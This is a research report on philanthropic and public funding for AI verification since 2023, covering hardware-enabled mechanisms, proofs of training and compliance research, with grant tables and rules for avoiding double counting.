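# Funding for AI verification research since 2023: who pays, how much, and what deployment would cost

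## What AI verification research is, and how to count its funding

AI verification means checking, with evidence the checker can trust, that an AI developer or a state follows agreed rules on how it trains and uses AI. Such a rule might cap the computation that goes into a single model, require a safety test before release, or forbid a particular use. Verification differs from evaluation, which measures how capable or dangerous a model is. A verifier checks whether the tested model is the one the developer runs, and whether the developer has another that nobody has tested. Researchers began working on the problem in earnest around 2023, and philanthropists and public agencies have since begun to fund it. The sums are modest and funders report them differently, so calculating a total requires first deciding what to count.

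### Why an agreement on AI needs checking

Governments have begun making promises about AI that nobody can check. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Even if both leaders meant it, an outsider cannot tell from a satellite picture or a press release whether a command system waits for a person, and both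 sides have a motive to let it act without one. An analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, argues that restraint by one side alone can leave that side worse off without making anyone safer. For example, an AI system could make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers handle it carelessly. A state that takes care while its rivals do not will face the same terrorists, with a weaker AI industry. A state that foresees this has little reason to sign an agreement unless it can check what the others do. Companies are in the same position. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) said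 that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, and that the laboratories want a neutral, government-backed way to confirm that a slowdown is happening.

Who does the checking also matters. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. An auditor whom the company picks and pays might satisfy a friendly government but would hardly satisfy a rival one.

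AI verification requires research, even though auditors and weapons inspectors have existed for decades, mainly because developers need to keep their systems secret. An inspector could settle most questions by copying a developer's model, training data and code, but those files are the developer's most valuable property, and a rival who obtained them would effectively have the system itself. Researchers therefore look for evidence that convinces the checker while revealing almost nothing else. The other reason is that the most capable adversaries are states, which can tamper with chips, falsify records and pressure witnesses.

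Verification is also only one part of a working agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides such agreements into the rules, the institutions that enforce them and settle disputes, and the technical mechanisms that detect or prevent violations. Even flawless verification achieves little if the rule is badly chosen, since a model can stay under an agreed limit on computation and still be dangerous. Some people also doubt that an international agreement is necessary. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity might let the United States control the most advanced AI development through domestic law, at least for a while. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

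### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues confine themselves to AI work on a large scale, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. In their scheme the party under inspection (the "prover") first declares which computing clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The checker (the "verifier") then has four things to establish:

- the declared models and outputs really came from the declared code and data;
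- those models, data and code obey the rules;
- no large undeclared job ran in a known data centre;
- no hidden data centre, or large scattered stock of chips, exists elsewhere.

A cheater will choose whichever of these the verifier covers worst, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest point. In the paper, a layer is a set of similar methods that could cover all four points on its own. States could use up to six layers together, so that a failure in one would not make the whole system fail.

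One layer of verification relies on security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make each chip keep signed records of what it computed. Confidential computing, which isolates a computation and lets the chip attest to the code it is running, could then allow tests on a secret model without exposing it. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but the verifier has to trust a chip that the other side may have designed, built or handled. Researchers on small budgets have also repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies.

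Two layers use separate devices for checking. Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, so the verifier can compare the traffic with the declared work. Analog sensors measure power draw, heat or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier re-runs samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides accept as secure, and checks whether all the declared jobs together account for the sensor readings. Engineers could fit both kinds of device to existing chips, but capturing all the traffic would require changes to the hardware around the chips, and the sensors have an error margin within which a small undeclared job can go undetected.

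The remaining three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations; interviewers try to catch staff who want to conceal them; and national intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. These methods need little new technology, and there are many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. It is much less clear how well the methods would work, since a state could confine a violation to a small, well-vetted group. The number of potential witnesses may also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

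The technical layers are immature, so research grants can do most there. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development, though they stressed that physical inspections could often stand in for missing technology. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed proofs of training, workload attestation and flexible hardware guarantees in its "requires R&D" tier. Some groups have started to build verification systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes a pilot system that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia chips.

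Spending on some of the six layers is also easier to find in public accounts than spending on others. Intelligence agencies do not publish what they spend on watching foreign data centres, and that spending would not appear in a list of research grants. A count of verification funding therefore mostly covers money for chips, devices, mathematics and policy research.

### Three kinds of funded work

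*Hardware mechanisms* are changes to AI chips, or to the devices and software around them, that make the chips' use easier to verify or restrict. Specialists usually call them hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs. The examples in Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* include chips that can prove which country they are in and chips that slow down unless they hold a valid licence. The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secured processor beside the AI chip that checks compliance with rules the parties can update by agreement. The category also includes work on tamper-resistant casings and attempts by friendly experts to break the mechanisms.

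*Proofs of training* are evidence that a given model came from the declared data, code and amount of computation. The evidence may come from re-running parts of the training or from cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Grants for this research tend to go to cryptographers and machine-learning researchers, who produce protocols and software.

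*Compliance-verification research* covers how to turn a rule into something a verifier can check, which methods to combine, and how inspections, interviews and institutions should work. The six-layer paper is an example. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate methods for verifying limits on research into better algorithms, including search warrants and reviews of training code. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Western and Chinese authors, sorts methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, a division close to the one used here.

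The categories overlap. An analog sensor, for example, is hardware, but its readings prove little until someone has re-run the declared work. A grant that spans two categories is best counted once, under what the recipient promised to deliver.

### Five rules for counting the money

Grants can be sorted by purpose into dedicated money, which is for AI verification, and adjacent money, which is for other work whose results verification could use, such as better security for chips that companies rent in the cloud. Baker and colleagues suggest a good test for doubtful cases, which is whether the work assumes that somebody is honest. Ordinary computer security assumes that the chip designer, the manufacturer or the cloud provider is honest, but verification between states has to allow for all of them colluding against the checker. When they wrote, in early 2025, adjacent research was plentiful,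 but most of the specific problems on their list received little or no work.

The usual mistake is to count a programme's whole budget as verification funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from several funders. It lists work on ways to verify developers' safety claims as one task of one new division, within an expansion that covers four areas. Unless FAR.AI or a funder publishes that division's share, the right entry is "adjacent, amount unknown".

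Funding labelled "verification" may pay for other things. California's SB 813 provides for certified independent AI verifiers by 2028, as Stan (2026) explains in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, but these bodies vouch for safety, and money for them may pay for ordinary model testing. Longview Philanthropy's call for work on "AI verification" lists enforcing American export controls and protecting models from theft among its aims, as well as supporting treaties. This report counts such a call as dedicated funding because its stated subject is verification, and notes that some of the money may serve other ends.

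Funders announce what they may spend, then award sums to named recipients, then pay them, and the figure can shrink at each step. In one call, Longview Philanthropy wrote that it expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. An analyst who reports this as $10 million spent is treating the top of a forecast as money paid, and may overstate the true sum fivefold. In the same call, Longview raised the possibility of an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million for a new organisation to build FlexHEGs. That was one of the five kinds of work the call covered, so adding the two ranges counts some of the money twice. Baker and colleagues listed $4.1 million as granted for FlexHEG research in 2024 and the Longview range only as expected. Adding the two would give $6.1 million to $14.1 million, but neither end of that range would measure money that anyone had received.

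Awards may also not be paid in full. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports technical research, states in its *Secure AI Grant* that it awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, but it may pay larger grants in instalments that depend on progress. Recommendations should be counted as awards only once a donor has accepted them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for donors such as the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, expected to distribute $19.86 million in its main 2024 round. It then published recommendations beyond that sum in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), hoping that other donors would fund them.

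A funding total should include each grant only once, but philanthropic money often changes hands several times, and everyone who handles it may announce it. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists three funders for the 2024 round of FlexHEG research, including Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also mentions the institute's part in that round. Adding the institute's contribution to the round's total would count it twice.

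Regranting, in which one fund gives to another that then makes the final grants, can also cause double counting, but less visibly. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants on long-run risks, reported $982,469 in grants in July 2021 and had received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). An analyst who added the two funds' lists together could count up to $675,000 twice.

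Announcements from government coalitions can also lead to double counting. The Alignment Project, a coalition for research on keeping AI systems under human control, opened with over £15 million and later added £12 million to reach £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Counting the launch, the addition and the new total separately would give £54 million. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026), a member of the coalition, announced four Canadian projects of its own, and Amii (2026), an institute in Alberta, then announced two of those four again. Each body is reporting what it did, so none of this is deceptive. Recording each grant once, under its final recipient, with the chain of donors in a note, avoids the double counting.

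Every sum should be converted to one currency at the exchange rate on a stated date, ideally the date of the award, and multi-year grants should be divided by their length before years are compared. CIFAR's projects, for example, have $165,000 for one year, presumably in Canadian dollars. A second year is possible but should be counted only once CIFAR grants it.

**General support** is money given to an organisation as a whole, which decides how to spend it. These grants should be listed separately, without guessing what share goes to verification. Counting them in full would overstate verification funding, while counting them as zero would leave out real work. For example, RAND paid for its paper on the six layers with income from its operations and gifts from many supporters, and named no grant for the paper itself. Its list of supporters includes both organisations that give money and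 organisations that recommend where others should give it, so readers cannot tell from the list whose money paid for the research.

Some funding leaves no public record. The Long-Term Future Fund made public reports optional for its grantees in 2021, and Longview Philanthropy works largely by advising private donors, who need not publish anything. In-kind support is also easy to miss, because it may not appear in lists of grants. Stan reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in its inquiry into the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that OpenAI had paid for the credits. Where a funder publishes no figure, the entry should read "not published" rather than zero, because nobody outside the fund knows the amount.

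### The same five grants, counted three ways

The following example is invented, including the exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound. An analyst wants to know how much went to AI verification in 2026 and finds five entries:

1. A foundation opens a call for verification hardware worth "up to $10 million". By December it has awarded $3 million to named teams and paid them $1 million.
2. A donor gives $2 million to a regranting fund, for work on proofs of training.
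3. That fund awards the same $2 million to a university group over two years and pays half of it in 2026.
4. A government runs a £6 million alignment programme over three years. One project in it, worth £600,000, studies how to make training runs reproducible, which a verifier could one day use.
5. A donor gives $5 million in general support to a policy institute, where one team among several works on verification.

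| Invented entry | Everything at face value | Dedicated, awarded | Dedicated, paid in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware call | $10m | $3m | $1m |
| Gift to the regranting fund | $2m | – | – |
| Fund's award to the university | $2m | $2m | $1m |
| Alignment programme | $7.5m | – | – |
| General support | $5m | – | – |
| **Total** | **$26.5m** | **$5m** | **$2m** |

The largest total is more than thirteen times the smallest, even though the analyst read every document correctly. Most of the gap comes from counting the hardware call's ceiling and the alignment programme's full budget. The exchange rate hardly matters, since at $1.35 to the pound the first total would rise by $600,000.

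For most purposes, the $5 million is the figure to quote, with its label, because awards to named recipients are the last stage that funders regularly make public. The analyst should also list the reproducibility project as adjacent ($750,000 over three years, or $250,000 a year) and the $5 million of general support as unspecified. If all of that additional money turned out to serve verification, the awarded total would reach $10.75 million, which is the most these five entries can support and still well under half of the first total.

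## Philanthropic grants for verification hardware

Philanthropic funding for verification hardware has come mainly through two calls for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran the first in 2024 and published the amount it recommended for each recipient. Longview Philanthropy ran the second in 2025 and announced how much it expected to spend, but named no recipients in the call or in its review of that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors have also made a few hardware grants outside the 2024 round. The fund's published grants for verification hardware and closely related tools total between $5.5 million and $6.1 million for 2024 to 2026, and more than four-fifths of that was from 2024.

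### What the 2024 round asked for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund opened its FlexHEG round in the second half of 2024. It estimated that donors would give $1 million to $4 million, set a deadline of 6 October and planned to award the grants by the end of December.

A FlexHEG has two jobs. The first is to check that each computation follows the agreed rules, inside the machine that runs it. This takes a secure processor with compliance software, an interlock that sends every instruction through that processor before the AI chip can execute it, and connections that supply the information the rules depend on. The fund nicknamed this part a "firmware lawyer". The second job is to stop the chip's owner from bypassing these checks. This takes sensors that detect tampering, a way to disable the chip when they do, and a power source that keeps the system working when someone unplugs the machine.

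Suppose two states agree to cap the computation in a single training run. The secure processors count the operations and stop the run at the cap. If an owner opens a casing to remove the interlock, the sensors detect it and the chip stops working. If the states later lower the cap, they jointly sign and broadcast a new rule, which the chips load without hardware changes. The chips need to send back very little information, since the fund wanted designs in which a chip sends nothing out unless its owner has reviewed and approved it.

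The fund hoped that local checking of this kind would make chip registers, location tracking and even human inspections unnecessary. It did not expect a FlexHEG to withstand every attack by a state. Training a leading model already took tens of thousands of chips, and a cheater would have to break into that many devices, so the fund thought it would be enough to make each break-in expensive and likely to fail. This argument is good for physical attacks on individual chips but weaker for a design flaw that all the chips share, because a cheater who finds one could exploit it on every chip with little extra effort.

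The fund set its technical goal in technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in operation). It expected most components to start at levels 2 to 4, which run from a concept on paper to a part that works on a laboratory bench. It wanted them to reach level 6 or 7, where a prototype works in conditions close to real use. Teams had 12 months to build and document their prototypes.

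To meet that schedule, the fund offered to write bonuses into grant agreements for teams that finished by agreed dates, and it asked applicants how they would use more money to finish sooner. A team that earned a bonus might therefore receive more than the sum the fund had recommended.

Applicants had to state what would count as success and when they would deliver it. The fund's examples included a prototype with a video demonstration and all its software and schematics, and a report with a detailed design of one component. Teams could also apply to attack other people's designs or to challenge the assumptions behind FlexHEGs. By default, recipients had to release their work under open licences, because rival states will trust a mechanism only if their own experts can examine it. The fund allowed exceptions for designs that would become easier to defeat once published, such as tamper-evident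 parts.

Individuals and companies could apply only from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, while charities could apply from other countries too. The round therefore excluded Chinese companies, although the fund wanted a mechanism that rival states could all trust.

### Who received the $4.1 million

Four "recommenders" assessed the applications for the fund, and two of them, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named publicly. Each recommender estimated how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant, since the first $100,000 might let a team hire an engineer while a fifth $100,000 might add little. The donors similarly estimated how much to rely on each recommender. The fund's software used both sets of estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and the donors then made final adjustments.

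The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable. A listed grant may therefore not have had the support of all four recommenders, although none of them used the option to object publicly to a grant.

The donors were Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended these grants:

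| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | – | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | – | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | – | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | – | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | – | $85,000 | $461,000 |
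| Oregon State University | – | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute with the University of Massachusetts Amherst | – | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | – | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit | – | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

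Three companies (Earendil, Amodo and TamperSec) received 74% of the money. Earendil received the most, $1,342,000 across its two projects. Tallinn gave only to companies, the Future of Life Institute gave only to universities and nonprofits, and Borgeson gave to every project. The fund did not explain the split. One possible reason is that charities find it legally simpler to give to other charities.

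The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* includes a 2024 advertisement for a software engineer at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. At that salary, the round would pay for 12 to 16 years of one engineer's work, before equipment or overheads. The two smallest grants, to Mila and the Center for AI Safety, would each pay for about a month. They could hardly have built hardware with that, so a fair count of attempted prototypes would leave them out.

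The $4.1 million is the total the fund recommended. The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead if donors found them too difficult or time-consuming to arrange, and that others might be added later. In November 2026 the fund's full list of grants still included all nine with the same sums, so the plan had apparently not changed. But that list also shows only recommendations, so it does not confirm that anyone received the money.

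The amount a fund recommends can be much larger than the amount it has paid. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down the $34.33 million recommended in the 2025 main round. Only 18% had already reached recipients, through advances that the fund calls Speculation Grants. Another 28% was pledged as matching funds, which recipients would receive only if they raised money from other donors. The fund published no such breakdown for the FlexHEG round.

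The fund lists the two Earendil grants as support for named projects and the other seven only as "general support". The rule in the previous section would normally put general support in a separate column, but these seven belong with the dedicated money because the fund considered only applications related to hardware-enabled governance.

The Future of Life Institute's 2024 grants page, which covers only some of that year's grants, lists $1 million for hardware. The other grants listed support advocacy, policy research, economics and journalism.

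### Prototyping grants outside the round

Tallinn also paid for FlexHEG work through the fund's Initiative Committee, where he and two of the fund's advisers discuss possible grants and a few anonymous voters approve or reject them. The committee approaches recipients itself and takes no applications.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists four grants for FlexHEG prototyping in 2024. The company Saturn Data received $500,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, received $200,000. The other two entries are identical, each listing $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, so they may be one grant that the fund entered twice. The total is $900,000, or $800,000 if one entry is a duplicate. None of these grants is in the table above, so they add to the $4.1 million.

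Searching the same list by recipient can be misleading. The list includes $4 million from Tallinn to Mila in 2024 for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Mila's share of the FlexHEG round was $29,000, none of it from Tallinn. Counting the $4 million as hardware funding would overstate Mila's share more than a hundredfold.

### Hardware in the 2025 and 2026 rounds

The fund has announced no second FlexHEG round, and hardware projects now compete for funding with everything else the donors support. No grant in the 2025 round was labeled FlexHEG. The closest was $186,000 in general support for Ulyssean, a company that the fund's 2026 list describes as working on "AI verification and security tools". The fund had already awarded $170,000 of that as an advance.

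In the much larger 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its donors to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a donor. Together they gave TamperSec a further $598,000 for "hardware security for AI verification and model weight protection" and gave Ulyssean $338,000. Moskovitz supplied about 60% of the money for these two companies.

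Two other 2026 grants are better counted as adjacent to verification. Trustless TEE received $1,174,000. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the isolated part of a processor that confidential computing relies on. Security Level 5, an organisation that shares its name with the top grade of a well-known scale for protecting AI models from theft, received $439,000. Verification could use the results of both, but the fund describes both grants only as general support. The round also included large grants to technology organisations, such as $2,975,000 for Oath Technologies, but the list does not explain their purpose. The count excludes these grants until it is clear what the organisations build.

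| Year | Grant | Sum recommended | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | FlexHEG round | $4,099,000 | Dedicated |
| 2024 | Initiative Committee, FlexHEG prototyping | $800,000 or $900,000 | Dedicated |
| 2025 | Ulyssean | $186,000 | Verification tools, perhaps not hardware |
| 2026 | TamperSec | $598,000 | Dedicated, shared with protection against theft |
| 2026 | Ulyssean | $338,000 | Verification tools, perhaps not hardware |
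| 2026 | Trustless TEE | $1,174,000 | Adjacent |
| 2026 | Security Level 5 | $439,000 | Adjacent |

The dedicated grants total about $5.5 million, or about $5.6 million if the possible duplicate is counted separately. Ulyssean's grants raise the total to between $6.0 million and $6.1 million, and the two adjacent grants would bring it to about $7.7 million.

Hardware's share of the fund's recommendations has shrunk. In 2024 the FlexHEG round was worth about a fifth as much as the main round. In 2026 TamperSec and Ulyssean together received $936,000, which was 1.5% of the main round and less than a quarter of what the donors had recommended for FlexHEGs in 2024. The donors may have been waiting for results or thought that Longview was covering the field, or fewer hardware teams may have applied. The fund publishes only the applications it recommends, so outsiders cannot tell whether money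 or good proposals were in short supply.

The fund also announced themed rounds for 2026. *SFF-2025 S-Process Grant Round*, an entry in Granted AI's grant directory, lists climate change, animal welfare and a subject abbreviated to HSEE as themes, but not hardware. The fund's sister company has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between AI laboratories, which is for verification but not hardware. The minimum prize is close to the total for dedicated hardware in the fund's lists since 2024.

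### Longview's 2025 call

Longview Philanthropy's call covered hardware-enabled mechanisms in general, including FlexHEGs. It closed on 6 June 2025, and Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million for five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes of mechanisms;
- casings that protect the mechanisms from tampering and fit existing chips;
- attempts by friendly experts to break new and existing mechanisms;
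- a dedicated organisation to build FlexHEGs;
- workshops and conferences for researchers in the field.

Longview wanted mechanisms deployable within one to five years. It therefore preferred software updates and add-on devices over changes to the design of new chips, and required proposals to work with current hardware, especially Nvidia's leading chips.

The first of its four priorities for prototypes was *location verification*, which would help the United States enforce export controls. Servers at known places send a signal to the chip and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. Longview wanted an accuracy of 100 to 500 kilometres, which is often enough to identify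 the country.

A prototype already existed, but it relied on the server's ordinary processor behaving correctly. It also needed testing against theft of the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, since a thief could use the key to reply from a location of their choosing.

*Offline licensing* slows chips that lack a valid licence. The issuer could combine it with location verification and refuse licences to chips in a forbidden country. Longview asked for prototypes on existing Nvidia chips and for ways to protect the keys that sign the licences.

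*Bandwidth limiters* restrict how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model. A leading model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and copying 500 gigabytes at one megabyte per second would take a thief almost six days. A basic limit is easy to write in software but hard to keep in place when the attacker is a state or an employee with privileged access. This priority has more to do with security than with treaties.

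The fourth priority was *analog sensors* that can tell, for example, whether a chip is training a model or merely running one.

Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund disagreed about how much hardware can do on its own. Longview sorted possible cheaters into three groups. It thought a verifier could check ordinary companies without special hardware, because they are not usually looking for ways to break the rules. States that cheat openly would probably defeat any mechanism. Longview focused on the group in between, cheaters who fear being caught, because a good chance of detection could deter them. It also expected inspections, cameras and rules against moving chips to support the hardware.

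The Survival and Flourishing Fund had hoped to make inspections unnecessary. Longview's position is easier to defend because it requires only a mechanism that makes tampering risky. A mechanism that replaces inspectors has to hold up for years in a building the other side controls. Longview also claims less about what the money can achieve, since the hardware would be one of several costs.

The FlexHEG organisation was the largest item. Longview considered starting it with $2 million to $10 million and wanted working devices in two to three years. At the salary used above, that funding would pay for about 6 to 40 engineer-years, and Longview expected a FlexHEG to take many person-years to build and secure. The 2024 round had spread 12 to 16 engineer-years over nine grants, with results due in one year. Those teams could work on single components, but the new organisation would have had to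 deliver the complete device.

Longview assumed that the large chipmakers might handle manufacturing at scale, and did not expect its grantees to do so. It thought outside research could provide products that companies could sell to chipmakers, demonstrations that a mechanism works, answers to open technical questions, and software that uses the mechanisms. Even if a grant succeeded, others would have to pay most of the cost of deployment.

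Applicants to the call sent at most 300 words. Longview aimed to reply within a month and promised a decision within about three months of a full application, so most awards should have been settled by around the end of 2025.

In a post about that year, Longview Philanthropy reported that it had directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects and that its AI team had "helped catalyze" hardware-enabled mechanisms as a field. Longview did not name any hardware grantees in the post or give a total for hardware. The expected range would be 4% to 20% of the year's giving, which is too wide to estimate what Longview awarded.

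The silence is probably due to how Longview raises its money. Its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. Longview's summary of them mentions policy work, model evaluation, biological misuse and the social effects of AI, but no hardware. Most of the rest of the money goes through private funds, open to people who give more than $100,000, or comes from individual donors whom Longview advises. Longview sends its reports on the private funds only to their donors, so that it can support riskier or confidential projects.

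Confidentiality is justified here because publishing who is working on a tamper-proof casing could help people who want to defeat it. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the call spent $2 million, $10 million or some other amount. The correct entry for the Longview awards is therefore "not published", with the range noted as an announcement.

A smaller complication is that Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund share a donor, Tallinn. In 2024 the fund listed two general support grants from him to Longview, totalling $1,222,000. Such grants usually pay for staff and offices. If Longview used any of the money for hardware awards, though, an analyst with both organisations' records would have to subtract it from one of them to avoid counting it twice.

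### What the grants have produced

If the donors paid on schedule, the 12-month period for the 2024 prototypes ended around December 2025. The fund published its announcement before the work began, and its grant lists give amounts and purposes but not results. These records therefore don't provide a firm cost per prototype, and there is little evidence from other sources.

Amodo, which developed the pilot system of network taps and re-computation, received the largest single grant, $1,229,000. That amount is at best an illustration of what the pilot cost. The grant was for general support, so Amodo could spend it on other work, and other customers or donors may have paid for part of the pilot. The system isn't a FlexHEG, since it observes chips from outside and can't control what they compute.

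PL Network's directory of technology teams lists one that designs open, tamper-proof computing hardware that can enforce rules such as export controls or safety tests. The team reports that it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues and has raised "philanthropic seed funding". The hardware described closely matches a FlexHEG, but the entry does not include the donor or the amount, so the prototypes cannot be linked to any of the grants above.

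Apart from the Center for AI Safety, which received general support, TamperSec is the only 2024 recipient to reappear in the fund's 2025 or 2026 rounds. Donors may have liked its first results, and the stated purpose of the 2026 grant is more precise than that of the first. But a grant needs only one enthusiastic recommender, and the recommenders change from round to round, so a second grant is weak evidence that the first one worked. The absence of the other teams is equally weak evidence that they failed, because they may have finished their projects, found other backers or never applied again.

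Published designs would be stronger evidence, and the fund's open-licence rule should make most of them available. The rule exempts tamper-evident parts, which TamperSec's name suggests it works on, so a lack of public designs from the company would prove little.

The "requires R&D" rating in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more informative about the FlexHEG as a whole, because it came about four months after the first prototypes were due. Individual components may well have reached level 6 or 7 by then, but the complete device probably had not.

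Seven of the nine grants were large enough to pay for a prototype. The round cost roughly $590,000 per prototype if each of the seven led to one, $1 million if four did, and $4.1 million if only one did. The lowest figure is probably too low, because the fund also accepted paper designs and attacks on existing ones as results, and some of the seven teams may have chosen those.

The fund could replace this range with an actual figure at almost no cost by publishing what it finally paid and which projects met their conditions for success and delivery dates. Every applicant had to state those conditions and dates.

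## Grants for cryptographic proofs of training and compliance research

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the recipient and amount of each of its hardware grants. Funding for proofs of training and compliance research is harder to trace because hardly any of it is labelled "AI verification". Science agencies, defence agencies, companies and large foundations provide it under broader funding for cryptography, computer security or AI governance. Analysts can identify who funded work on the proofs by starting from finished papers. Fewer grants name compliance research, so the best evidence for its funding is what funders' calls for proposals accept.

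### Who paid for the papers on proofs

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, often with award numbers. An analyst can look up each award in the agency's database and estimate how much of it went into the paper. The estimate is mostly guesswork, since one award may support dozens of papers over several years and authors rarely say how much they spent on each.

Yonadav Shavit worked on two of the earliest papers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), he proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could sample some chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's declared training run. He thanked 20 people for their advice but named no funder. Three of them (Mauricio Baker, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim) later co-wrote the RAND paper on six layers of verification.

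Four months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) showed how to check a developer's declared training record. The developer hands over its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. A language model does unusually well, for a short time, on text it has just trained on. The verifier can therefore test whether each saved copy shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have used at that stage, and re-run the stages that look suspicious. The method misses small additions of undeclared data. Canada's science council, NSERC, supported Choi, and both Choi and Shavit held AI fellowships from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Shavit may well have held his when he wrote the earlier paper, so that paper may have had a funder even though it names none.

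In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) measured which parts of training take the most computation to prove. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lists the paper under one of its awards. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved each training step of a network with 10 million parameters, then combined the proofs so that a verifier needs to check only one short proof for the whole run. The paper's entry in a public archive of cryptography papers lists affiliations with the University of Maryland, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Google, but no grants. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem that re-running training on different chips gives slightly different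 results.

Other researchers work on proofs about finished models, such as proofs of inference, which show that a given output came from a given model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, proving training is much harder than proving inference because a training run is long, vastly larger and often partly random. *ExpProof* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the explanations that the owner of a secret model gives for the model's decisions, and *Certified but Private* (2026) applies them to guarantees about how a neural network behaves. Shamsabadi, in *Brave Research and academic collaborators design a new framework*, describes a proof that a developer trained a model under a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Brave, which makes a web browser, has a commercial interest in this because it wants to train advertising models without leaking facts about individual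 users.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested their system on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, the largest in this group. Their software records a fingerprint of the model after every update and re-runs a random sample of the updates. Anyone can then check whether a particular piece of data was used in training.

| Work | Funders and employers named |
|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | None |
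| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | NSERC; Open Philanthropy |
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | NSF |
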